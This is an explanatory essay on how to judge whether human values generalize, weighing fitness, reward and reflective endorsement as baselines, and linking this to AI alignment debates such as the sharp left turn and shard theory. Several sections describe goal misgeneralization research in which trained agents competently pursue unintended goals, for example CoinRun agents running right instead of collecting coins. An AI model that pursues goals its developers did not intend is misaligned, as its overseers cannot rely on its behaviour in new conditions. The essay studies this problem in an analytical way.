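# Choosing the baseline for judging how well human values generalize

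## Three claims about whether human values generalize well

Published work on learning and AI safety gives conflicting answers about how well human values generalize. Values generalize well if what people learn in one set of conditions carries over well to different conditions.

A couple in their thirties use contraception, have no children and dote on a dog. One observer cites them as a failure of human values to generalize, because sexual desire and the urge to nurture evolved by producing surviving descendants, and this couple have both drives but no descendants. Another observer cites them as a success, because one of them learned to love a dog as a child and still arranges her holidays around a dog's comfort, now that she has an adult's income and freedom. The observers agree on the facts but use different *baselines*, the standards against which they score behaviour in new conditions.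 A third observer could ignore both descendants and childhoods and ask whether the couple would approve of the way they live if they knew more and thought it over carefully.

The first of these observers uses inclusive genetic fitness as the standard, the second uses within-lifetime reward, and the third uses reflective endorsement. Each standard belongs to a different stage of one causal chain, which runs from selection among genes to an adult with opinions about her own wishes.

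### From selection to reflection

Gene variants that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common in the next generation. *Inclusive genetic fitness* is an individual's success in getting its genes into later generations, through its own offspring and through help to relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. A child has half of a parent's genes by descent and a niece has, on average, a quarter of an aunt's, so an aunt whose help lets her sister raise two more children has done as much for her own genes as if she had raised one more child herself. Fitness is also relative. If every member of a species doubled its offspring, no variant would gain on any other. For this reason, Steve Byrnes (2025) notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, that average fitness across a species cannot rise.

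Selection affects thoughts only indirectly. It changes the mix of genes in a population about once a generation, and the genes then build brains that do their own learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates the difference in pace. Assuming two learning updates per second and twenty years per generation, which he calls conservative, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generational update by selection.

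Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay, sets out Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. It can do very little of this at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs the reflexes a newborn needs immediately and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of a related theory, similarly describes a newborn as having reinforcement circuitry fixed by the genome and a neocortex that starts out random, like an untrained artificial neural network.

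*Within-lifetime reward* refers to these built-in signals, such as those tied to food, pain and company, that strengthen or weaken behaviour during one life. None of them signals fitness itself, because a signal that arrived only with survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything, as Asterisk explains. Genes instead build signals for things that used to lead to survival and reproduction, such as sweet food when the body is hungry, warmth, play, exploration and the company of others. The set differs between species, and a beaver may well get a reward for picking up sticks. The essay adds that the theory is far from validated in its details, but the dispute about baselines depends only on its outline, in which a fixed source of reward trains a learner.

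Learning then turns reward into values. A person's *values* are what she steers towards across many situations, as shown by her choices and plans and not only her words. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example of how a value might form. Someone sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward. The brain traces the reward back to the thoughts that led to it (credit assignment) and strengthens them. These might include the decision to spend time with the friend or the idea of telling a joke. The strengthened thoughts then influence later decisions in similar situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, developed the theory. They call such an influence a shard and hold that human values consist of shards.

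The dog fits the same pattern. When a six-year-old girl comes home and the dog greets her, she feels pleasure, and her brain strengthens whatever brought her to the dog. After hundreds of afternoons she knows what the dog likes and fears, and at fifteen she turns down a trip because nobody else would feed it. By now she acts for the dog's welfare even when it is ill and gives her no pleasure. Her value is the lasting disposition that many rewards, each an event in her brain, left behind.

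Nobody's genes contain a description of that particular dog, or of most other things that people come to care about. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The hardwired circuits have no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to use patterns in the learning subsystem to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Once they have learned to do this, a modern concept like "colleague" can set off a very old signal. A puppy can also set one off, since Byrnes counts puppies among the things that partly engage the social instincts, the drives he thinks people's most cherished values ultimately come from.

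People disagree about how much of a person's character comes from learning. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) attributes adults' kindness and productivity mostly to innate drives and little to their parents' rewards and punishments. *The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics to criticize Pope and Turner's theory.

The last stage is a person's judgement of her own wants. Byrnes gives the examples of people who take Ozempic because they dislike their hunger, or Adderall because they dislike the way their attention works, and he also lists hormonal birth control. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a common intuition behind such choices, that the desires a person endorses come from a fundamentally different place than mere urges. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval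 that a person would give after fuller information and careful thought. This can differ from what she approves of now. Someone may happily buy a flat-faced puppy today and withdraw her approval once she learns how badly many of these dogs breathe. Most people also think it normal for their values to shift over the years, so dropping a value is not a failure by this standard if the person would approve of having dropped it.

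A *distribution shift* is a change between the conditions in which a person or system learned something and those in which it now uses it. The relevant change depends on the baseline. For fitness, the shift is from the world in which selection shaped human genes (Byrnes uses Africa 100,000 years ago) to a world with ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. For within-lifetime reward, it happens within one person's life, between the childhood in which a woman learned to love dogs and an adulthood in which she has money, lives in a new country or holds great power. For endorsement, either change can matter, and so can learning new facts.

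Pope objects to treating the change from ancestral to modern life as the usual kind of shift, because no ancestral human grew up on the savannah and then moved into a modern environment. Ancestral and modern people each learned from scratch in their own surroundings, and he calls them different "training runs". On his account, a comparison between them is between two separately trained learners, not between one learner's behavior before and after a change in conditions.

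### The three claims

The verdicts on the couple now turn into claims about people in general:

- Relative to inclusive genetic fitness, people misgeneralize: in modern conditions they competently pursue things that led to descendants only in older ones.
- Relative to within-lifetime reward, people generalize well: in new conditions they go on caring about what rewarded experience taught them to care about.
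- Relative to reflective endorsement, people generalize well: what they steer towards in new conditions is mostly what they would approve of after fuller information and careful thought.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. Selection built the reward circuits, and reward helped form the values that a person later reflects on, but each cause had to agree with its effect only in the conditions where it was at work. In a modern city, circuits that led to descendants on average in ancient Africa can produce a lasting attachment that leads to none.

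The scores can differ in other ways too. Suppose a man loved the noise of a large family as a boy and has seven children of his own. At sixty, when he understands what his wife gave up for them, he concludes that he should have wanted fewer. He does well by fitness and by reward, but badly by endorsement on this point. Or suppose a woman spent her happiest childhood hours hunting with her father. After much reading and thought, she gives up hunting for good, and she stays childless to run an animal shelter. She does badly by fitness, and her childhood love of hunting has not lasted, but she approves of the whole course of her life. These cases are not evidence of how common either pattern is, but they show that a measurement can settle one claim and leave the others open. For example, a fall in the birth rate is relevant to fitness, but it doesn't show whether the people who had fewer children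 would endorse their choice.

### Why the question became a dispute about AI

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some objective, and then they use it in conditions that the training did not cover. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have used humans as an example of what a trained system pursues in new conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, treats natural selection as the training process, fitness as the objective and humans as the trained system, and observes that humans do not explicitly pursue fitness. He calls this "the only case we know about". Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to new domains but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intended, does not. His human examples are condoms and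 the love of good food. In his view, people now understand fitness perfectly well, and the cleverer ones are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they have no wish to rewire themselves to eat only for the sake of reproduction. Soares returns to the point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, where he uses birth control and ice cream to argue that people's values failed to carry over, not their knowledge of what leads to fitness.

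Pope, Turner and Nora Belrose start from learning within a human life instead of from evolution. AI training adjusts the learner itself, as childhood does, whereas selection adjusts only the genes that build the learner. Pope therefore considers learning within one life much more informative about AI than evolution, though he adds in a footnote that this is a very low bar. He and Turner developed their theory to explain how reward produces values in a human brain, and *Shard Theory* describes humans as the only existing generally intelligent agents that learn by reinforcement. Both camps thus claim that humans provide a unique precedent. In an essay that Byrnes quotes at length, Pope and Belrose write that most people take on the values of their culture pretty well and are reasonably pro-social, though they concede that many are selfish when they can get away with it. The exchange drew attention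 beyond the forums where it began. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope's essay against the sharp left turn won the $50,000 first prize in a 2023 contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Other optimists also dispute the premise about fitness. Byrnes names Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may one day settle the universe.

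## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can test the claim that human values generalize well until they have fixed six things:

- who or what learned: one person, a group of people, or the human genome
- the baseline: fitness, within-lifetime reward or reflective endorsement
- the old conditions, in which the learning happened
- the new conditions, in which someone observes the behaviour
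- the measure, which is what the observer counts
- the threshold, which is the score that counts as "well"

Here is an invented claim about dog lovers that specifies all six, so a survey could show it to be false. Among people who grew up with a dog and emigrated after the age of thirty to a city with few dogs, at least seven in ten give time or money to dogs every month of their first year there. The learner is each emigrant, and the baseline is within-lifetime reward because the claim concerns what rewarded experience taught them to care about. The old conditions are everything before the move, and the new conditions are the first year after it. The measure is monthly giving, and the threshold is seven in ten.

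### How an open item changes the verdict

Whether conditions count as new depends on whether the claim is about a person's own learning or about genetic evolution. A house with a dog is part of the old conditions for an emigrant, whose learning began in childhood, but it is new for the human genome, because most selection on the genome happened before anyone kept dogs. It also matters whether the claim is about a group or about each of its members. If seven of ten emigrants care about dogs as much as ever and three stop caring, the group's average falls by only 30%, even though three people have lost the value entirely.

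The old conditions need a careful description. Suppose that every dog a girl met was friendly. She may have come to love dogs, or only friendly dogs, and nothing in her childhood shows which. If she later moves to a foreign city and avoids the strays there, one observer will report that she lost her love of dogs, and another will report that her value stayed the same. Whether this question comes up depends on the new conditions. If all the dogs in the city were well-behaved pets, both values would lead to the same behaviour.

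People who agree on the baseline can still disagree about the measure. Suppose the emigrant would now enjoy spending Saturdays at the beach more than at an animal shelter, but she keeps going to the shelter. She fits the *continuity reading* of the reward baseline, on which people in new conditions keep the values that their earlier rewarded experience gave them, but she is a counterexample to the *maximizing reading*, on which they still do what yields the most reward.

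A result of 70% passes if the threshold is two thirds and fails if it is 90%. The figure also means little without a comparison. If 72% of similar people who stayed at home still give to dogs, the move cost almost nothing. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build a comparison into their measure for AI systems. They use *regret*, the gap between the best expected score that any way of acting could earn in a situation and the expected score of the system's own way of acting:

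regret(π) = max V(π′) − V(π)

Here π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), V is the expected score under the intended goal, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Measuring regret prevents a harsh situation from looking like a failure of values, because even the best possible score is low there.

### The definition of goal misgeneralization

Machine learning researchers have worked out these details for one kind of failure, *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the training signal only in the old ones. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them.

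Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that reached its conference version in 2022, set two conditions. The system must earn low reward in the new conditions, and it must still act as if it had a goal. To check for a goal, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the system takes. On one explanation an agent is pursuing some reward function R. On the other, a "device" is following a fixed rule d with no goal behind it. Each explanation covers many possible reward functions or rules, so they add up the possibilities and weight each one by its prior probability η:

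p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The system counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they constructed on a grid of squares. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random after the starting point changed had a probability of about 0.07. Both paths miss the goal, but only the efficient one is goal misgeneralization, because the wandering one is a failure of ability.

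*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition about ability. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which the paper provisionally takes to mean that a little extra tuning would make it do so, and its actual behaviour must fit some other goal. The definition covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally or wants anything. By this standard, a couple who could have children but choose a dog may be misgeneralizing relative to fitness, while a couple who want children but cannot conceive are not, because they lack the ability. It is less clear what "a little extra tuning" would mean for a person.

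Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the old and new conditions explicitly. On their definition, a system trained on an objective U misgeneralizes if:

1. its behaviour is optimal for U throughout the training conditions, and
2. in the new conditions its behaviour is optimal for some other objective and very far from optimal for U.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this failure can happen whenever two objectives call for the same optimal behaviour throughout training but sufficiently different behaviour elsewhere. A training process that has no preference among equally capable systems may then produce one that pursues the wrong objective. They don't estimate how likely this is, and they put no number on "very far from optimal", so anyone who applies the definition has to choose a threshold. Applying the definition to humans and fitness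 would also require that ancestral people behaved optimally for fitness, which would be very hard to establish.

A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows how two objectives can agree in training. An assistant studies Alice's past flight bookings to learn how she weighs cost, stops and night flights. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The weights +1, −5 and +2 explain her two past choices equally well. An assistant that settles on those weights books an expensive night flight, the worst flight on offer. Alice's past choices contained no errors, but they didn't include enough cases to rule out the wrong weights.

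### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of a level, must avoid deadly obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" therefore lead to the same moves.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The reward signal was correct throughout, giving 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. For the test, they moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

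An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it, and found that their agents missed it somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected most of its coins by accident.

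Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept learning the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, while in the third game 1% was enough.

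Even after the test with moved coins, the agent might have been heading either right or for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached this wall, it kept going, so "go right" was the better description. These agents also contain a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change its estimates. The two components had learned different goals, and neither goal was the coin. A claim about what such a system values has to specify which component it is about, which is another reason to specify the learner first.

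### The gaps between fitness, reward, values and endorsement

Because reward stands between selection and a person's values, the distance from fitness to those values consists of two gaps.

The fitness–reward gap is the difference between what led to descendants and what the brain's circuits reward. It corresponds to *misspecification*, in which a training signal differs from what its designer intended or, here, from what selection favoured. The reward–values gap is the difference between what the circuits reward and what the person learned to pursue. When a change of conditions opens this gap in a person who is still competent, it is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.

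Shah and colleagues make the same distinction for AI systems. They separate the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective that they use in training, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behaviour. A difference between the ideal and design objectives is misspecification, and a difference between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* adds that a system can have both problems at once.

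Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by a badly behaving system's score on its signal, which is high if the signal is misspecified and low if the system has misgeneralized. A man who eats ice cream every evening and enjoys it, but ruins his health, has high reward and reduced fitness, so the fault lies in the fitness–reward gap. A man who grew up hungry, became rich, and still eats cheap tinned food in case the money runs out gets far less pleasure from his meals than he could. His problem lies in the reward–values gap, and his habit may or may not reduce how many descendants he has.

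The claim that "humans misgeneralized from fitness" merges these two cases, because it compares fitness with what people pursue and leaves out the reward in between. Langosco and colleagues make this comparison when they mention that humans care more about food or love than about maximizing their descendants. Whether this is a mistake depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the genome, selection is the training process and the reward circuits are part of what it produced, so the whole gap between fitness and behaviour can count as misgeneralization. If the learner is a single brain, fitness was never part of its training signal, so that gap doesn't show how closely the brain's values follow the reward that trained it.

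The two gaps need different fixes. A developer who finds a misspecified reward has to correct it. In CoinRun the reward needed no correction, and more varied levels solved the problem.

A further comparison is the values–endorsement gap, the difference between a person's values, meaning what she steers towards, and what she would endorse on reflection. A man who learned to love slot machines may still enjoy them and seek them out, so his values and his reward agree. If he would be glad to lose the desire, only the values–endorsement gap is wide.

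Each of these gaps can exist without any change of conditions. The gambler may have wanted to be free of slot machines from the first week. Testing generalization therefore requires comparing the size of a gap before and after the change. If the gap was equally wide in the old conditions, the values may have been bad by that baseline, but they didn't generalize badly.

### Separate training runs

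Pope objects to the evolutionary comparison on the grounds that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs. This objection concerns the old conditions, and it holds for within-lifetime reward. For a woman who has lived in a city all her life, traffic, supermarkets and contraception are part of the conditions in which she learned her values. Her behaviour there shows what city life taught her, so it cannot show how well her values carry over to something new.

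The argument is weaker when fitness is the baseline. A modern child inherits reward circuits that selection shaped mostly in other environments, so the city is a shift for those circuits. Pope accepts that human values have diverged almost completely from fitness, but he regards this as a predictable result of how evolution works and denies that it is evidence about what to expect from AI training.

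Changes within one person's life are a better test of the reward baseline. But Pope describes people as "continuously 'trained'" throughout their lives, so on his account there is no obvious moment when the old conditions end.

Shah and colleagues run into the same problem in an experiment with an agent that never stops learning. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees in small worlds that hold at most ten trees each. Trees grow back more slowly when few are left, so the best strategy is to cut sparingly. The agent starts out clumsy, and any improvement in chopping earns it more reward. Once it becomes skilled, it cuts down all the trees in most of its worlds, then earns almost nothing for a long period before it learns to cut sparingly. Shah and colleagues count everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as training. By that rule, the skilled agent misgeneralizes when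 it first meets a shortage caused by its own skill, and does well later, after it has learned from shortages.

The same rule works for people. When a woman emigrates at thirty, her first thirty years are the old conditions, and her first months abroad test the values she brought with her. After twenty years abroad, her behaviour is a mixture of what lasted and what she learned there. The same change happens faster with a new drug. Someone deciding whether to take a first dose has to rely on values formed without the drug. By the hundredth dose, the drug has rewarded the behaviour that led to it many times, so a craving is a result of new learning. The table shows when each change counts as a shift.

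| Situation | Shift relative to fitness? | Shift relative to within-lifetime reward? |
|---|---|---|
| City life, for someone raised in that city | Yes | No |
| First months in a new country | Yes, if life there differs from ancestral life | Yes |
| Twentieth year in that country | Yes, if life there differs from ancestral life | Little, because most of it is now familiar |
| First dose of a new drug | Yes | Yes |
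| Hundredth dose | Yes | Little, because the drug is now part of the learning |

We have experimental evidence on how old and new learning combine, though it comes from simple AI agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then retrained copies of them to find a different object, for 108 agents in all. They tested the agents' preferences by offering them 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had not seen before.

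The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that no longer brought a reward. Where the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. If people learn in a similar way, a migrant's early values would both persist and affect which new ones she acquires. But a small network that learns two tasks in a maze is weak evidence about people, and studies of migrants would be much more informative.

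### A worked example: the sweet drink

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two agents live where there are three foods. Sweetness and energy are both 8 for fruit, 3 for roots and 1 for leaves. Sweetness is the agents' within-lifetime reward, and energy stands in for fitness. One agent has learned the rule "take the sweetest food" and the other has learned "take fruit". Both choose fruit at every meal, so no observer can tell them apart.

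Then a calorie-free drink becomes available, with a sweetness of 10 and an energy of 0. On reflection, both agents would rate the drink 2 and fruit 9, with roots and leaves below fruit. The first agent now takes the drink, while the second still takes fruit.

| Baseline | "Take the sweetest" chooses the drink | "Take fruit" chooses fruit | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness (energy) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
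| Within-lifetime reward (sweetness) | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Reflective endorsement (rating) | 2 | 9 | 9 |

If the baseline is fitness, the agent that takes fruit generalizes perfectly and the agent that takes the drink fails completely. If the baseline is reward, on the maximizing reading, the agent that takes the drink does better. If the baseline is endorsement, the agent that takes fruit does better again. On the continuity reading of reward, the two agents tie, because each keeps the rule it learned from experience.

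The agent that takes the sweetest food follows its reward exactly, but it goes hungry because sweetness no longer indicates energy. Its failure comes entirely from the fitness–reward gap. The agent that takes fruit passes up the sweeter option, and this reward–values gap keeps it fed. An observer who measured only the distance from fitness would find no fault with the second agent and miss that it had departed from its training signal.

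The threshold determines whether that departure counts as bad generalization. The fruit agent still gets 80% of the available sweetness, which passes a 75% threshold but fails a 90% one. Its behavior might not meet Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because a regret of 2 out of 10 is hardly "very far from optimal".

Some experience with the drink during training might not have changed either rule. If the drink had been on offer at one meal in a hundred, the best possible average sweetness would have been 8.02 per meal, and an agent that always took fruit would have averaged 8.00. A loss of about a quarter of one per cent gives a learner very little reason to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a system can pursue the wrong goal and still score close to the best possible in training if the informative cases are rare enough.

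If we judge by fitness, the result also depends on which new food arrives. If the drink is replaced with honey, which has a sweetness of 10 and an energy of 12, the agent that takes the sweetest food now gets the most energy available. The agent that takes fruit gets 4 less, though neither agent has changed its rule.

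## Scoring human behaviour against genetic fitness

Even people who agree to use fitness as the baseline can reach opposite verdicts, because three different measures go by that name:

- *Relative frequency* is the share of the next generation's genes that are copies of one individual's genes. Inclusive genetic fitness is a measure of this kind.
- *Abundance* is the number of members a species has, or the number of copies of its genes that exist.
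- *Trait function* is the degree to which the traits that selection favoured still operate as they did at the time.

The couple with the dog show how much these measures can differ. They have no children, so they pass no genes directly to the next generation. But their species numbers more than eight billion, and they still feel the sexual desire and urge to nurture that they inherited.

### Relative frequency

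Some of the evidence concerns motives. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) imagines offers that a person who cared only about fitness would accept. In one, a stranger offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that calculates, with more foresight, how to get the same benefits, such as settling in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that indifference to art will put off potential mates, the stranger will make you just attractive enough to compensate. In a harsher offer, you die at once, and something that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible uses your atoms. Soares would refuse both and expects his readers to feel the same. He argues that even parents' love for their children is not a love of genes, because he thinks they would still love children who gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

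One reader objected that a secret fitness maximizer would also refuse the first offer, because accepting it would harm their prospects in today's culture. The objection is fair for answers people give in public, but weaker when someone considers the offer privately.

A bigger limitation is that these thought experiments test what people want, and people can score well on fitness without wanting it. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, supposes that each human 100,000 years ago was near a local maximum of fitness. Given how everyone else behaved, no small change in one person's behaviour would have left many more copies of that person's genes. Yet nobody wanted fitness, because nobody had heard of it. On his account, the lack of this desire began to matter much more once people could transform their surroundings and had options their ancestors never faced.

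Byrnes remarks that if people explicitly wanted to maximize their genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. In reality, sperm banks pay the donors. In the comments on Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), which takes the other side of the dispute, Byrnes adds that even people who understand fitness and know that donating eggs or sperm would raise theirs often don't donate.

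By a rough calculation, a father of two passes on one genome's worth of genes, since each child carries half of his. Ten more children through a sperm bank would add another five genomes' worth, and other people would raise the children. His regret, the gap between the best score available and his actual one, is therefore large. Not every man has this option. A reader of Soares's essay found that sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants and that customers then pass over many of those. Still, a man who cared about little besides passing on his genes would at least apply, and most men never do.

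Falling birth rates seem to support the same conclusion. They are usually measured by the total fertility rate, which Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2026) defines as the average number of live births women would have if they all lived through their reproductive years and a given year's birth rates applied throughout. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people…* (2026), 131 of the 237 countries and areas that the UN tracks are now below 2.1, and about 68% of the world's people live in them.

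Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level this year. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper, *Terra Incognita*, by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University. They adjust the UN's 2026 figure of 2.23 for recent birth registrations and conclude that the true rate is at most 2.19. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20, which reflects higher child mortality in poor countries. They acknowledge that a difference this small could be a measurement error, and the UN's central projection is that fertility won't fall below replacement for another two decades, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. But low rates are no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was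 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran.

But these averages don't measure relative frequency, since an equal fall in everyone's births would leave each person's share unchanged. A low birth rate is evidence of low relative fitness only if some people reduce their families more than others, or if people could easily have had more children. Both conditions seem to hold. In a rich country, a couple with six children can expect all six to grow up, which few ancestral couples could, and most couples stop far short of six. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay adds that the people with the most control over their family size choose, on average, to have fewer children.

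Small families could still be good for fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and perhaps those children will do so well that the parents end up with more descendants. The effect would have to be large, because a couple who have two children instead of four will have as many grandchildren only if each child has twice as many children.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested whether having fewer children and investing more in each raises long-term fitness in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, across four generations in all. Descendants of smaller families did better socially and economically, especially in families that were already well off, but they did not have more children to make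 up for the smaller family they came from. The study was observational and covered one wealthy country in one century. Even so, it counts against the most obvious way to reconcile small families with high fitness, because the extra investment improved children's prospects without a matching increase in the number of descendants.

None of this applies to everyone. A reader of Soares's essay knew people who based all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring, though she called them a small minority. Byrnes thinks there is almost certainly somebody who knows what inclusive genetic fitness is and wants to maximize it.

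### Abundance

Cannell considers all this irrelevant. He takes evolution's score to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and he estimates that humans outscore a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, so his estimate implies that a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members. Because the score is a total for the species, people who use condoms or have no children hardly affect it. Cannell compares Soares to an engineer who criticizes one detail of a design and overlooks how well the whole performs.

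His threshold for failure is extinction or something close to it. He argues that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations that had died out this way, and we find none. He concedes that we could only be here to look if our own species had escaped this fate. A commenter suggests that there may be no ruins because intelligent species hardly ever evolve. Since we know of only one such species, the absence of ruins is weak evidence about how often intelligence makes a species lose interest in reproducing.

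Falling birth rates do little to change a score this high. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of around nine billion in about 2056. If each generation after the peak were a quarter smaller than the one before, the population would take 32 generations, or nearly a thousand years, to shrink by a factor of 10,000. Most people alive today could stop having children and humanity would still be far from failure as Cannell defines it.

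Katja Grace reaches a similar conclusion in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), and according to Byrnes's summary, she and Cannell both count the possible settlement of space in humanity's favour. But Cannell himself insists that forecasts are not evidence, and he uses this rule to dismiss predictions that humans will go extinct or abandon biology. The same rule excludes the settlement of space. It also excludes the prediction, made by several of his commenters, that groups with many children will replace groups with few and raise fertility again. That may well happen, but it would be evidence about the genes and cultures of later generations, not about how people behave now.

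It is also unclear what would count as abundance in such a future. If people's descendants were computer simulations, or if medicine replaced DNA with some other molecule, human genes could be said either to have multiplied or to have disappeared. Byrnes points out that the history of life so far is what we would expect whether evolution's score counted literal DNA molecules or the same information in any format. Anyone who wants to score the future by abundance therefore has to choose a definition first.

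A species' abundance is also weak evidence of what its members pursue. A commenter on Cannell's essay suggests measuring success by total body mass, and notes that only cattle are ahead of humans on this measure, because humans breed them for food. Their lead therefore doesn't show that cattle are especially good at pursuing fitness.

### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

The most important objection to Cannell is that natural selection does not favour whatever raises the total number of genes. The commenter TekhneMakre demonstrates this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of A makes all members, carriers or not, reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than other members, but every copy of B helps all members reproduce slightly more.

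The original example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that each organism has only one parent and normally leaves two surviving young, and that the habitat has room for a fixed number of adults. Carriers of A leave 10% more young than non-carriers. If *p* is the share of the population that carries A, the harm multiplies everyone's output by 1 − 0.6*p*:

young per non-carrier = 2 × (1 − 0.6*p*)

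young per carrier = 2.2 × (1 − 0.6*p*)

| Share carrying A | Young per non-carrier | Young per carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 2.07 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 100% | – | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The harm is the same for carriers and non-carriers, so it cancels out in the comparison. Carriers leave 1.1 times as many young at every stage, so A's share rises every generation, going from 10% to 90% in about 46 generations. Until then there are enough young to fill the habitat, and a count of adults would show nothing wrong. Soon afterwards the average falls below one and the population begins to shrink, eventually by 12% per generation, while A continues to spread.

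Gene B, by contrast, becomes rarer, even though the species would produce more young if every member carried it. If its carriers leave 10% fewer young than the others, a starting share of 10% drops to 9.1% after one generation and keeps falling.

Biology textbooks describe a similar process in plants. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and gets more of the water and nutrients, so trunks spread. But a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Once all the plants are trees shading one another, each produces less fruit than the original bushes did.

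Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species. If A is too successful, the populations that carry it may die out, and others with defences against such genes will take their place. He points to the defences that organisms have evolved against transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between groups exists but thinks it is far weaker than selection among genes in the same population. He also grants that while a species has room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring a higher total. But the room soon runs out, and then one gene can gain only if another loses.

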